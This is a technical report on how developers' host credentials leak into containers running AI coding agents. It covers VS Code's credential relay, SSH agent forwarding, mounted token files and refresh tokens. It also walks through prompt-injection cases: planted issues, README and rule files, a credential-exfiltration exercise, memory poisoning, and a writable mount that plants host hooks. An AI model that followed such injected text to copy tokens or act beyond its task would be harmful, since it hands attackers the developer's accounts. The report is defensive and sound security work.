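# Host credentials in AI agent containers: OAuth tokens, SSH and GPG agents, and lateral movement

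## Background: coding agents, containers and logins

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files and runs commands to do software work. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Many developers run their agents inside a container, a partitioned environment on their own computer, so that a bad command damages the container rather than the computer itself (the host).

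Code is usually stored on a code host, such as GitHub or GitLab, and a coding agent needs a login there to fetch a private repository or push a change. The most convenient login is the developer's own. Host credentials, meaning the tokens and keys of the machine's owner and access to the programs that hold them, typically give access to far more than the one project in the container. Once a developer has passed them into the container, an attacker who can run a single command there can act as that developer on outside services. The container doesn't prevent this, since the developer opened the connection on purpose.

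### What a container separates

On Linux, a container is a set of ordinary processes to which the kernel, the core of the operating system, gives a restricted view of the machine. According to Anthropic's guide to deploying Claude Code securely, each container has its own view of the filesystem, running processes and network but shares the host's kernel. A process in the container can't read the developer's home directory because that directory doesn't exist in its view of the filesystem. The shared kernel is a well-known weak point, since a bug in it could let code break out of the container. Stronger isolation, such as a virtual machine with its own kernel, reduces that risk, but code can misuse a borrowed login without exploiting a kernel bug or leaving the container.

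A container with nothing from the host in it is of little use to a developer, so developers give it access to parts of the host, most commonly through a mount, which makes a host directory appear inside the container as well. When a developer mounts the project directory, the coding agent's edits change the files on the host. Everything else in that directory is also visible inside the container. Anthropic warns that even a read-only mount of source code can expose credentials, because projects often contain files of passwords and keys. An agent with read-only access can still copy those files.

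A mounted socket is a less obvious gap in a container's isolation. It is a local endpoint through which a process in the container can talk to a program on the host. A Unix socket appears in the filesystem like a file, so a developer can mount it like one. The host program answers requests from inside the container while running outside it, with whatever rights it has there. The same guide describes a good use of this, in which the developer starts the container with no network, runs a proxy on the host, and mounts only the proxy's socket. Every outgoing request must then pass through the proxy, which can restrict destinations and keep a log. But if the host program hands out passwords, processes in the container can get them through the socket, and the only protection is what that program checks before it answers.

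A container with its own view of the network can still have network access. A coding agent usually has to download packages and connect to its model provider, so most developers leave the connection on. The container's traffic then goes through the host, and the container can often reach the same internal company servers as the host.

### Why developers switch off the permission prompts

A coding agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop. The program sends the model a task, and the model returns a request to open a file or run a command. The program carries out the request, adds the output to the text so far and sends it all back to the model, which returns the next request. The loop ends when the model returns a message that the task is finished, perhaps after hundreds of commands.

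When Claude Code launched, it asked the developer for approval before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. These prompts were a weak safeguard. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users approved roughly 93% of them and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Anthropic has since added an automatic mode in which a second model screens the actions and catches about 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviors.

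Anthropic publishes a ready-made development container for Claude Code so that the agent can run unattended, without the developer approving each action. The container's isolation replaces the approval prompts, which is a sensible trade for the host's own files. It is a much worse trade for a login that the developer has brought into the container, because the prompts were the remaining check on that login and isolation doesn't stop the agent from using it.

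### Indirect prompt injection

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a coding agent reads, and the agent follows them. For example, an attacker can file an issue (a bug report, which almost anyone can write on a public repository) that includes a passage addressed to coding agents. When a developer asks the agent for a fix, the agent program fetches the issue and adds it to the model's context, the text the model works from. The context then contains both the developer's request and the attacker's passage, and no hard technical barrier makes the model treat only the request as instructions. Models are trained to tell the two apart, but they do so imperfectly. When a model fails, it outputs the attacker's command, and the program runs it with all the permissions available in the container. Scanning for malware doesn't help much because, as Anthropic points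 out, a GitHub connector can pass such checks and still load a README (the text file that introduces a project) with planted instructions into the model's context.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, wrote 314 attack texts and planted them in coding-rule files, the style guides that developers download for their coding agents to follow. They then ran Cursor and GitHub Copilot on ordinary refactoring tasks, with commands approved automatically. In Cursor's automatic model setting, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the project. Attacks aimed at credentials succeeded 68.2% of the time on average. The researchers counted an attack as a success if the target command ran at all, but a manual check of a sample found that about nine in ten successes had run to completion. Rule files favor the attacker because coding agents are supposed to obey them,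 which is not true of an issue filed by a stranger.

These results are for models from the first half of 2025, and newer models do far better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported roughly 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what the model does. The Opus 4.7 figures come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which may not be the test used for Opus 4.5, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

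By July 2026 Claude models were scoring so close to the ceiling on that benchmark that Anthropic retired it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document of test results released with the model, reported results on a replacement with more varied and realistic scenarios. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen. The corresponding rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, but its competitors' models may have had extra safeguards switched on that its own did not, which would have favored the competitors.

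The same system card also tests attacks on Opus 5 in coding scenarios, which are closer to this report's subject. An automated attacker, tuned on earlier models, made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. With the model's extended reasoning on, 0.56% of attempts succeeded (about 45 of 8,000), spread across 13 scenarios. A filter that inspects incoming text for injected instructions cut this to 0.18% of attempts and 4 scenarios. The per-attempt rate is more relevant to the risk from a stray poisoned page, while the scenario count is more relevant to an attacker who keeps trying.

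Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact setup they are attacking and risk detection each time they repeat an attempt. That is fair, but an attacker who poisons a popular repository can reach many users and doesn't need a particular victim. If the planted text has a 0.2% chance of hijacking a coding agent each time one reads it, a thousand readings will produce two hijacked sessions on average.

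Judging by the published summaries, later releases have changed these results little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, shows the model matching or beating Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it reports, but cautions that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Cheaper models seem to be catching up, which matters because developers use them as helpers to the larger ones. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers in coding tests, though it trailed them on a separate Gray Swan benchmark.

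A developer with a current model faces a small chance of a hijacked session on any given day, and no vendor claims to have eliminated that risk. Resistance to injected text also doesn't help when the bad instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, Anthropic had a researcher trick an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. One of the prompt's setup steps sent the contents of the employee's cloud credentials file to an outside address, and Claude Code carried it out in 24 of 25 repetitions. This was direct injection. The instruction came from the user, whose requests the model is trained to follow, so nothing about it looked suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment work in such a case, namely blocking the outgoing request and keeping the file out of reach, which for an agent in a container means keeping it outside the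 container.

### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

Any program the employee ran could use the cloud credentials file. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning permission that any process in an environment can use just by running there. Nobody has to grant the permission for a particular command, and the remote service receives a valid login whichever command used it.

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes an attack on a coding agent in a container that has keys in its environment variables (named values that every program started there receives) and a connection to internal services. The agent runs commands that a README suggests for analyzing the code. The commands inherit the keys and send them to an attacker's server, even though every component works as intended. Goel built a small test system on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and ran each scenario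 ten times without defenses. The system acted on instructions injected through repository files in nine of ten runs, and it behaved unsafely in all ten runs of the scenario about secrets in environment variables. These rates come from few runs on a minimal system, so they are weak evidence about commercial products, but they do show that an attacker has to add very little once the keys are in the environment.

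Norm Hardy named the underlying problem in 1988, long before language models, in a short paper called *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the same directory held the billing records. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

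A deputy, in this sense, is a program that has its own authority and acts on requests from others. It becomes confused when it uses that authority to do something the requester could not have done alone. Hardy's remedy was to attach permission to each request, so that the compiler would open the customer's file with the customer's rights and its own file with its own rights. A coding agent with a developer's login is also a deputy, and it is unusually easy to confuse because it may take requests from any text it reads, whereas Hardy's compiler took them only through a fixed set of inputs.

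An attacker who has gained access to one system can use it to enter others, which is often called lateral movement. Ordinarily, the attacker has to hunt for passwords or find a second weakness first. If the attacker gets into a container that already holds a login for other systems, most of that work is unnecessary.

### Four ways of handing over a login

How far an intruder can move depends on which login the developer handed over, and in what form. Ruth, an invented developer, has write access to 40 GitHub repositories. She has one SSH key, the private half of a pair used to log in to remote machines, which GitHub and three of her company's internal servers accept. She also has one GPG signing key, which she uses to mark her commits (recorded code changes) as her own. Her coding agent runs in a container and works on one of the 40 repositories, where it reads an issue containing malicious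 instructions and follows them.

The task needed write access to one repository. What the injected command can reach beyond that varies with the arrangement.

| Way of handing over the login | What a process in the container gets | What an injected command can do with it | How long that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A readable secret, such as a token in a file or environment variable | The secret itself | Copy it out and use it from anywhere | Until the secret expires or someone revokes it |
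| A socket that returns a secret, such as a link to the host's Git password store | The secret, on request | Ask once, then the same as above | Until the secret expires or someone revokes it |
| A socket that only signs, such as one to an SSH agent or GPG agent | Signatures, never the key | Log in or sign as the developer, from inside the container | While the socket stays open, though the results remain |
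| A proxy that adds the secret outside the container | Replies to requests that the proxy lets through | Send any request that the proxy allows | While the container can reach the proxy |

The first arrangement is the simplest and the most exposed. Most of the secrets in question are bearer tokens, strings that give access to whoever presents them, from any machine. If Ruth's token has a scope (the set of resources and actions it allows) covering everything she can do on GitHub, the attacker can write to all 40 repositories, even after the container is deleted. The second arrangement keeps the token out of the container's files but still exposes it. Git normally gets its passwords from a credential helper, a program it calls whenever it connects over HTTPS, and a socket can forward that call to the host. The helper returns the token as plain text, so an attacker in the container can get it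 with one request and then use it as in the first arrangement.

SSH and GPG agents are background programs on the host that hold private keys and use them on request. Ruth's SSH key never enters the container, so the attacker can't copy it. But while the socket is open, an injected command can use the SSH agent to log in as Ruth to GitHub and the three servers, if the container can reach them. Closing the socket prevents new logins, but it doesn't undo changes the attacker already made on those servers, and commits signed with her GPG key will still have valid signatures.

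A credential proxy is a program outside the container that adds the real credential to requests passing through it, so an attacker inside the container can't read the credential. How well this protects Ruth depends on the proxy's rules for using it. If the proxy accepts only requests for the repository she is working on, the attacker is limited to that repository. If it attaches her full login to every request bound for GitHub, the attacker has write access to the same 40 repositories as before, for as long as the session lasts.

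## VS Code: Git logins shared with containers and remote machines

Developers who use Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, often share their logins with containers without deciding to. The editor's Dev Containers extension opens a project inside a container while the editor window stays on the host. Commands typed in the editor's terminal run in the container, as does a coding agent started from that terminal. The extension lets the container use logins the developer already has on the host, so that Git works there immediately.

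### What the extension shares by default

According to Visual Studio Code's *Sharing Git credentials with your container*, the Dev Containers extension automatically copies the developer's `.gitconfig`, a file of personal Git settings, into the container at startup. If the developer has a credential helper on the host, Git in the container can use the logins saved there, and "no further setup is required". If an SSH agent is running on the host, the extension automatically forwards it to the container. The extension can also share GPG keys for signing commits, but the developer must first install GnuPG, the program that uses them, in the container.

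How much VS Code can share depends on the host. Macs typically have an SSH agent running already. On Windows and Linux the developer may have to start one, and Microsoft's page includes a Linux script that does so at login and loads a key. An SSH agent with no keys loaded is no use to an attacker. For HTTPS, Visual Studio Code's *Source control FAQ* recommends the Git Credential Manager helper on all three systems, and Git for Windows includes it. Many developers will therefore have an SSH agent or a credential helper ready to share before they open their first container.

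The copied `.gitconfig` is usually the smallest risk of the three. It mostly holds a name, an email address and preferences, and the extension copies it unchanged, including settings that make no sense in the container. *Streamlining Devcontainer Workflow* (2023), a guide from the security company SpecterOps to signing commits with keys from the password manager 1Password, tells readers to delete one section from the copy because it points to a program that exists only on the host. The copy is a greater risk if the developer has ever written a token into the file, because the container then has the token too.

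### How one HTTPS fetch brings a token into the container

Suppose Git in the container fetches a private repository from GitHub over HTTPS.

1. Git requests the repository without a login, and GitHub refuses.
2. Git runs its credential helper with the instruction `get` and passes it a short description of the login it needs, including the protocol (`https`) and the host (`github.com`).
3. In the container, that helper is only a small script with no passwords of its own. It sends the request through a socket to VS Code, which is running on the host.
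4. The host's real credential helper looks up the saved login for GitHub.
5. The username and password come back through the socket, and the script prints them as plain text. Git reads them and repeats its request to GitHub with the login attached.

Microsoft's page doesn't describe the relay, but users' error reports show parts of it. In *Private Hugo Module plus Dev Containers pass-through authentication*, a forum thread by a user of the website generator Hugo, the error message includes the request, with the words `git-credential-helper` and `get` followed by the protocol. According to *Git http auth broken in devcontainers*, a thread on the forum of Cursor, an editor built on VS Code, the script reads the socket's address from an environment variable, and the fetch fails if no program is listening there.

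The "password" in the last step is normally a token. GitHub no longer accepts account passwords for Git commands. According to Git's manual, some servers instead accept a personal access token or an OAuth token, which an application receives when a user approves its access on a sign-in page. Both are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so reading the script's output is enough to steal the login.

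Any process that can use the relay can get the Git login it returns. The request doesn't include which program is making it or why, so the host's helper receives the same request whether the developer is fetching code or an injected command is collecting tokens. The attacker doesn't have to understand the socket, because Git comes with a documented command that gets the username and password from the configured helpers and prints them for scripts that need a login.

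According to Git's manual, Git's request to a credential helper also leaves out the repository's path by default, so a login saved for one repository on a server is used for every other repository on that server. The `useHttpPath` option includes the path. A developer could use it to keep a different token for each repository, but it doesn't limit a token that GitHub accepts for all of them.

The request can also name other servers. Microsoft's description doesn't restrict sharing to the code host that the project uses, so if the developer's credential helper also has a login for a company GitLab server, a process in the container can presumably get that too. Microsoft also says that the host will reuse credentials entered in the container, which means that the container can write to the host's password store as well as read from it.

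### Huang's test with a remote machine

An obvious precaution is to give the coding agent its own token, limited to a single repository. Gabriel Huang (2026), in *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, tried this and found that it didn't work. He was running OpenClaw, an AI agent program that he instructs over WhatsApp, around the clock and without a container on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. He also edited code on the Pi from his own computer using Remote-SSH, a VS Code extension that does for a remote machine roughly what Dev Containers does for a container.

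Huang took two precautions before the test on 2 February 2026. He limited OpenClaw's GitHub token to the repository it was supposed to work on, and he set `ForwardAgent no` in his SSH configuration, which keeps the SSH agent on his own computer from being available on the Pi.

1. Huang connected to the Pi with VS Code and started a small background program inside tmux, a tool that keeps a terminal session running after the user has left. He then disconnected VS Code.
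2. Over WhatsApp he asked OpenClaw to restart the program in that session, which it did. This was the sort of chore he kept it for.
3. He asked OpenClaw to clone (download a full copy of) a private repository that had nothing to do with its work, from the same tmux session. The clone failed. Git had tried to reach a socket belonging to VS Code, and the connection was refused.
4. Later he reconnected VS Code to the Pi to debug some unrelated code, and sent OpenClaw the same request. This time the clone succeeded, and OpenClaw listed the repository's files, one of them named `INTERNAL_ONLY.md`.

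No attacker took part, and OpenClaw did only what Huang asked, but an injected command in that session would have had the same access. The variable that points to a forwarded SSH agent was empty in his logs, so the SSH setting had worked as intended and the login had come by a different route.

That route starts when VS Code opens a terminal and its Git extension adds environment variables that make Git request usernames and passwords through VS Code. Visual Studio Code's *May 2020 (version 1.46)* (2020) briefly describes this mechanism. The tmux session inherited these variables when Huang started it and kept them after he left. They contain a socket's address but no login. While VS Code was disconnected, no program answered at that address. Huang writes that the socket didn't exist, but a refused connection usually means that its file was still there with nothing listening. When he reconnected,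 VS Code reused the server program it had left running on the Pi, and the old address worked again.

So OpenClaw gained extra access when Huang opened his editor and lost it when he closed it, though nobody had changed its token or configuration. Any process running under his user account on the Pi could use the socket, and OpenClaw's commands ran under that account. A developer auditing the coding agent could easily miss this problem, because the extra access doesn't show up when the editor is closed, as in Huang's third step.

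Huang describes the exposure as lasting only while VS Code is connected, which is true of cloning but probably not of the token. The blog post *How VSCode Secretly Handles Git Authentication (And I Reverse Engineered It)* (moonlitpath, 2026) traces a push to GitHub from VS Code's terminal on an ordinary laptop with no credential helper configured. The same push had failed from a terminal outside the editor. In VS Code's terminal, GitHub refused the first request, and Git then ran a VS Code script twice, once for the username and once for the password. Git resent the request with the login attached about 0.3 seconds after the refusal. The script's prompts named `github.com` but no repository.

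The script returns the password to Git as text, as a credential helper does. If the remote version works the same way, a process in Huang's tmux session could have requested the token during the connection and kept using it from elsewhere after he closed the editor, though Huang didn't test this.

### Was GitHub Copilot responsible?

Huang attributes the leak to GitHub Copilot. He says that signing in to Copilot sets up the credential helper, and that signing out is the most direct fix. VS Code's documentation suggests the cause is an older, more general feature. Visual Studio Code's *April 2020 (version 1.45)* (2020) announced automatic GitHub authentication for cloning, pulling and pushing, including for Git commands typed in the editor's terminal. Copilot's first preview came more than a year later.

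VS Code currently handles GitHub logins through two built-in extensions. One holds the user's GitHub sign-in and, according to its README, makes it available to other extensions. The other publishes projects to GitHub and supplies the login for Git commands, which has a separate setting in VS Code's source code. Users can disable these extensions but can't uninstall them.

Huang's Copilot sign-in most likely created the GitHub session, which the built-in extension then used for Git. If so, he was right that his Copilot login was involved but wrong about which feature exposed it. A developer who has never used Copilot but has signed in to GitHub for another purpose, such as reviewing pull requests (proposed code changes), may therefore be exposed in the same way. Huang could probably have kept Copilot and switched off only the Git login.

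VS Code sets itself up as the program named in the `GIT_ASKPASS` environment variable, which isn't a credential helper in Git's sense. According to Git's manual, when no helper is configured, Git runs that program and reads the username or password from its output. A developer who removes every credential helper can therefore still have a working GitHub login in the terminal, as moonlitpath did.

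### Turning the sharing off

No single setting turns off all of this sharing. Microsoft's page on sharing credentials lists no setting that stops the extension from forwarding the credential helper or the SSH agent, so the developer has to block those two by other means.

| What VS Code shares | How to stop it | What stops working |
|---|---|---|
| The `.gitconfig` file | Set `remote.containers.copyGitConfig` to false | Commits in the container have no author name or email until the developer sets them there, and personal shortcuts are missing |
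| The host's credential helper | Add an empty `credential.helper` entry to the container's Git configuration, or remove the saved login from the host | Private fetches and all pushes over HTTPS, unless the container has another login |
| The host's SSH agent | Stop it, or unload its keys, before opening the container | Fetching and pushing over SSH, logging in to other servers, and signing commits with SSH keys |
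| VS Code's GitHub sign-in, in terminals | Set `git.terminalAuthentication` to false | Automatic login for Git commands in the terminal, though the editor's own Git buttons should still work |
| VS Code's GitHub sign-in, for all Git commands | Set `github.gitAuthentication` to false (`git.githubAuthentication` in the 2020 release) | Automatic GitHub login for the editor's buttons as well |
| VS Code's role as Git's password program | Set `git.useIntegratedAskPass` to false | Password prompts in the editor window, so Git asks in the terminal instead and an unattended command fails |

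The last two settings appear together in Coder's *Using and Configuring GIT_ASKPASS in VS Code*. Coder makes a platform that companies use to run development environments on their own infrastructure. VS Code's Git login sometimes overrode the platform's own, so Coder switched VS Code's off. A developer can use the same settings to give the coding agent only the login chosen for it.

Some of these changes are much weaker than others against an injected command. An empty `credential.helper` entry works by clearing the helpers listed before it. The socket to the host remains, so a command running in the container can still edit Git's configuration or contact the socket directly. The entry stops a coding agent from using the login by accident, but it won't stop an attacker who knows about the relay. Removing the saved login from the host will, but the user then has to type a password or token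 on the host too.

Turning off terminal authentication leaves a similar gap, because it changes only the variables that VS Code gives to new terminals. A tmux session that started earlier keeps its old ones. Someone in Huang's position would need to restart such sessions after changing the setting, or use `github.gitAuthentication`, which controls whether VS Code supplies the login.

A developer can also avoid SSH agent forwarding by starting the container with the separate Dev Containers command-line tool instead of VS Code. The VS Code extension does the forwarding, so a container started with the command-line tool gets no SSH agent unless the developer mounts the agent's socket. This means giving up the integrated editor, which is why many people use dev containers.

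For remote machines, Huang recommends connecting from a fresh editor window because he believes this starts a new server on the remote machine, but elsewhere in the same post he says this method reuses the old one. He also concedes that it isn't a full fix. His advice to keep long-running AI agents on a different machine from one's development work is sounder. Running OpenClaw under its own user account on the Pi should also have worked, since the socket was in a directory that Linux normally keeps private to one user.

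Microsoft's marketplace page for Visual Studio Code's Remote-SSH extension warns that a compromised remote machine could use the connection to run code on the developer's own computer. If an attacker has taken over a coding agent on the remote machine, this may be a greater risk to the developer than misuse of a borrowed GitHub token.

### Cursor, JetBrains and DevPod

Cursor has its own dev container extension. In *Git credentials are not remembered inside dev container*, Elwin complained in 2025 about having to log in for every Git command, and Cursor's staff replied that Cursor didn't forward the host's Git credentials but did support SSH agent forwarding. However, in *SSH forwarding doesn’t work with dev containers*, about a version from June 2026, staff confirmed a known bug in which the socket appears in the container but the keys behind it don't. Cursor users are therefore less exposed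 than VS Code users partly because of this bug, and fixing it would increase their exposure.

In JetBrains' GoLand editor, the developer either forwards an SSH agent or logs in to GitHub while setting up the container, according to the help page *Sharing credentials* (2025). DevPod, a tool that creates development containers for various editors, works more like VS Code. According to its *Reuse local credentials* page, it shares Git logins, SSH agent access and logins for Docker registries (stores of container images) by default, but shares GPG keys only on request. Unlike Microsoft's page, this one gives the command that turns off the Git helper. It also gives one for the Docker helper, but without the Docker login, the container can't pull or push private images.

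### What an injected command could reach

Suppose Ruth, the developer with write access to 40 repositories, opens her container from VS Code with the default settings. Her GitHub login is in the host's credential helper, and her SSH key is loaded in the SSH agent. She has given her coding agent a separate token for the one repository it works on.

The injected command can use the relay to get the GitHub login saved on the host, so it doesn't need that token. If that login has Ruth's full access, the attacker can write to all 40 repositories. The command can also use the forwarded SSH agent to log in to GitHub and to whichever of the three internal servers the container can reach.

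Ruth's one-repository token limits the attacker only once she has closed all three of these routes. If she deletes the HTTPS login from her host, the SSH agent still gives write access to the 40 repositories. If she also unloads the SSH key but has signed in to GitHub in VS Code, the editor may supply a token through its own Git login.

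## Mounted login directories: Claude Code, GitHub and cloud tools

VS Code's relay passes on little besides Git logins. Claude Code, GitHub's command-line tool and the cloud providers' tools each keep their own login, often in a hidden directory inside the developer's home directory (written `~`). A developer who wants these tools to work in a container can mount those directories, usually with one line of configuration each. Every process in the container can then read the files directly, without going through a program on the host that could block access.

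### Why developers mount them

Anthropic's documentation on development containers advises against mounting host secrets such as `~/.ssh` or cloud credential files, and recommends tokens that are short-lived or limited to one repository. It also warns that if a developer turns off permission prompts, the container doesn't stop a malicious project from sending out anything accessible inside it, including Claude Code's login credentials.

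The same documentation describes the inconvenience that leads people to mount the host's login directories anyway. By default, rebuilding a container deletes its home directory, so the developer has to sign in again each time. The browser is on the host, and if it can't connect back to the container, the developer has to copy a web address out of the terminal and paste a code back in. Other tools in the container need their own logins too. Mounting the host's directories avoids all of this, and the developer sees no sign of the added risk.

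For cloud logins, Anthropic suggests using environment variables or the cloud provider's workload identity (a way to recognize a running program without a stored key) instead of mounted files. Goel's tests showed that an injected command can read an environment variable as easily as a file. The variable is still an improvement because the developer passes in one chosen credential rather than a file that may contain keys for several accounts.

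### What the directories contain

Claude Code keeps its login, user settings and session history in `~/.claude`. According to Anthropic's *Authentication*, the login on Linux is in `.credentials.json`, which only the developer's user account can read. This restriction does little to protect the login in a container, because Claude Code has to read the file to log in and the commands it runs normally use the same account. *Claude Code credential & settings files*, from the documentation of the third-party tool scitex-agent-container, lists the file's fields as an access token, a refresh token, an expiry time, the scopes, the subscription type and a rate limit tier.

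The file can also contain logins for services unrelated to Anthropic. Claude Code connects to outside services through servers that use a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that version 2.1.257 on Linux stored access tokens for several MCP servers unencrypted in the same file, including one for a Cloudflare monitoring service.

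On a Mac, Claude Code normally stores its login in the Keychain, the system's encrypted password store, which a process in a container can't read. A Mac user who mounts `~/.claude` may therefore find that the container isn't logged in. Containers run Linux, so if the user then signs in from inside one, Claude Code writes the new login to `.credentials.json` in the mounted directory. This leaves the login in plain text on the Mac's disk, which the Keychain was supposed to prevent.

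GitHub CLI (`gh`) has moved in the same direction. When raiskila (2020) asked GitHub to document where the tool kept its logins, a maintainer pointed to `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml`. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the tool now uses the system's credential store and writes the token to a plain text file only if it finds no store or has trouble using it. Many containers have no credential store, so logging in inside a container will often leave the token in a plain text file.

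| File | Contents | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| `~/.claude/.credentials.json` | Claude access and refresh tokens, and tokens for MCP servers | Use the Claude account and the connected services |
| `~/.claude/settings.json` | Permission rules, plugins, and commands that Claude Code runs automatically | Run commands on the host, if the mount is writable |
| `~/.claude.json` | Email address, organization, personal MCP servers, and which projects the developer trusts | Learn whom to target, or mark a project as trusted if the mount is writable |
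| `~/.config/gh/hosts.yml` | GitHub account name and preferred Git protocol, and the token if there is no credential store | Act as the developer on GitHub, if the token is there |
| `~/.aws/credentials` | Access key ID and secret access key for Amazon's cloud service AWS, plus a session token for temporary logins | Use whatever cloud services the keys allow |

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

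An OAuth login can consist of two tokens. The application sends the access token with every request, and the service accepts it until it expires. The application uses the refresh token only to get a new access token, so the user doesn't have to sign in again.

GitHub (2026) announced in August that OAuth applications could opt in to access tokens that last eight hours, with refresh tokens that last six months. When the access token expires, the application exchanges the refresh token for a new pair. GitHub (2020) had introduced the same scheme for GitHub Apps, a different type of application, and published a sample server reply with the token type "bearer" and lifetimes in seconds: 28,800 for the access token and 15,811,200 (183 days) for the refresh token.

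An attacker who copies only the access token can use it for at most eight hours. One who also copies the refresh token can get new access tokens for months, and perhaps longer, because each exchange also returns a new refresh token. The access token's short lifetime therefore protects the developer only if the refresh token stays out of the container.

GitHub CLI added expiring tokens as an opt-in preview in version 2.103.0, released on 21 October, according to the announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026). By default, the tool still gets a token with no expiry date. When the preview is on, `gh` stores the refresh token alongside the access token, so a mounted plain-text file would expose both. A developer can instead pass only the access token into the container in the `GH_TOKEN` variable. `gh` never refreshes a token supplied that way, so an attacker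 who copies it loses access within hours.

Claude Code's stored login also includes a refresh token. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* (2026) covers a July report by the security firm Silverfort, which found that this token could be exchanged for new access tokens until someone revoked it. Silverfort also argued that any program on a Mac could silently read the login from the Keychain. Anthropic doesn't consider this a vulnerability.

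Anthropic offers a separate token for scripts and other settings without a browser. It lasts a year but can only make requests to the model, so it can't start Remote Control sessions or fetch the user's claude.ai connectors, the links between a Claude account and outside services. This token is often the better choice for a container despite its long life, because a thief could run up usage on the subscription but couldn't use it to reach connected services.

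### What GitHub CLI's login allows

When a user signs in through the browser, GitHub CLI requests the `repo`, `read:org` and `gist` scopes. Debian's *flow.go*, source code from an older version of the tool, lists all three, and according to GitHub's *gh auth refresh*, users still can't remove any of them.

The most important scope is `repo`. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, it gives full access to public and private repositories, including reading and writing code, managing collaborators and managing webhooks (automatic notifications to outside servers). It also covers some resources that belong to organizations, such as projects and team memberships. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* notes that no scope gives read-only access to private code. If a developer mounts this login for a coding agent that only needs to read one private repository, the agent therefore gets write access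 to all of the developer's repositories.

The other two scopes grant less access. `read:org` shows which organizations and teams the user belongs to, and `gist` lets the holder publish short files under the user's name. Debian's *git_credential.go*, from the same older version, adds a fourth scope, `workflow`, when GitHub CLI also acts as Git's credential helper. This scope lets the holder change the files that define automated jobs on GitHub's servers. GitHub warns that these files can expose the separate token it issues to each job.

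A token's scopes never give it more rights than the user has, so an attacker can't use it to add collaborators to a repository the user doesn't administer. If the user is an administrator, the attacker could add a second account as a collaborator, and that account would keep its access after the user revoked the token. The default scopes don't allow deleting repositories or adding SSH keys to the account. However, `gh` offers to upload an SSH key for users who choose SSH for Git, which presumably requires a broader token. An attacker with such a token could register their own key and keep using it after the token stopped working.

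### Why a read-only mount doesn't protect a token

A read-only mount stops the container from changing a login file, but the container can still copy the file, as it can with source code. The file has to be readable because the tool needs the token to log in.

A GitHub token is a bearer token, so by default a copy works from any machine, although some organizations reject requests from network addresses outside an approved list. An AWS secret key isn't strictly a bearer token, because the tool uses it to sign each request and never sends the key itself. However, anyone who has copied the file containing the key can sign requests too.

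Grafana Labs' *Keychain credential storage* describes a safer design in `gcx`, a command-line tool for the company's monitoring products. The tool's configuration file stores a reference to a login in the operating system's credential store instead of the login itself. The reference is tied to the file's location, so a copy of the file elsewhere can't be used to retrieve the login. Mounting the configuration directory would give the container the settings without the login. This protection is limited because `gcx` can fall back to plain-text storage.

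Read-only mounts can also cause trouble with refresh tokens. If Claude Code or `gh` renews its login inside the container, it has nowhere to save the new tokens. When a service replaces the refresh token at each renewal, as GitHub does, the copy on the host may stop working. This gives developers a reason to make the mount writable, which creates a second risk.

### Bind mounts and volumes

The mounts discussed so far are bind mounts, which share a host directory. The usual alternative is a named volume, which is storage that the container software manages separately from the developer's home directory. It survives when the developer rebuilds the container.

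Anthropic's documentation recommends mounting a named volume at `~/.claude`. Developers also need to set `CLAUDE_CONFIG_DIR` to the same location. Otherwise Claude Code puts `.claude.json` outside the volume, the next rebuild deletes it, and Claude Code repeats its first-launch setup. Developers can use one volume for all their projects or, as Anthropic's example container does, give each project its own by including `${devcontainerId}` in the volume's name.

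| Arrangement | What an injected command can read | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Bind mount of the host's `~/.claude` | The login, if it is in a file, and the session history of the developer's work on the host | Settings that Claude Code on the host will later follow |
| One volume for all projects | The login made in the container, and the session history of every project that uses the volume | Settings for the other projects' containers |
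| One volume per project | The login made in the container, and that project's session history | That project's settings |

Session history is worth protecting because it may include passwords from earlier commands. If projects share one volume, an attacker who gets into a minor project's container can also plant instructions for the others. Anthropic warns of this as persistent memory poisoning, in which a coding agent saves injected text in a file that it loads at every start.

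With a separate volume for each project, the developer has to log in once per project, which is little extra work. However, this doesn't limit what each login can access. If the developer signs in to the same Claude account in ten containers, an attacker in any one of them can steal a login to that account.

### From the container back to the host

A writable bind mount also lets the container affect the host. Claude Code's settings can include commands that it runs without asking the model. The `statusLine` command produces the text at the bottom of the window, and commands called hooks run at set points such as startup. If the host's `~/.claude` is mounted as writable, an injected command can change these settings from inside the container. The next time the developer starts Claude Code on the host, it runs the attacker's command there with the developer's full rights. The attack uses Claude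 Code's normal features, so it doesn't need a kernel bug.

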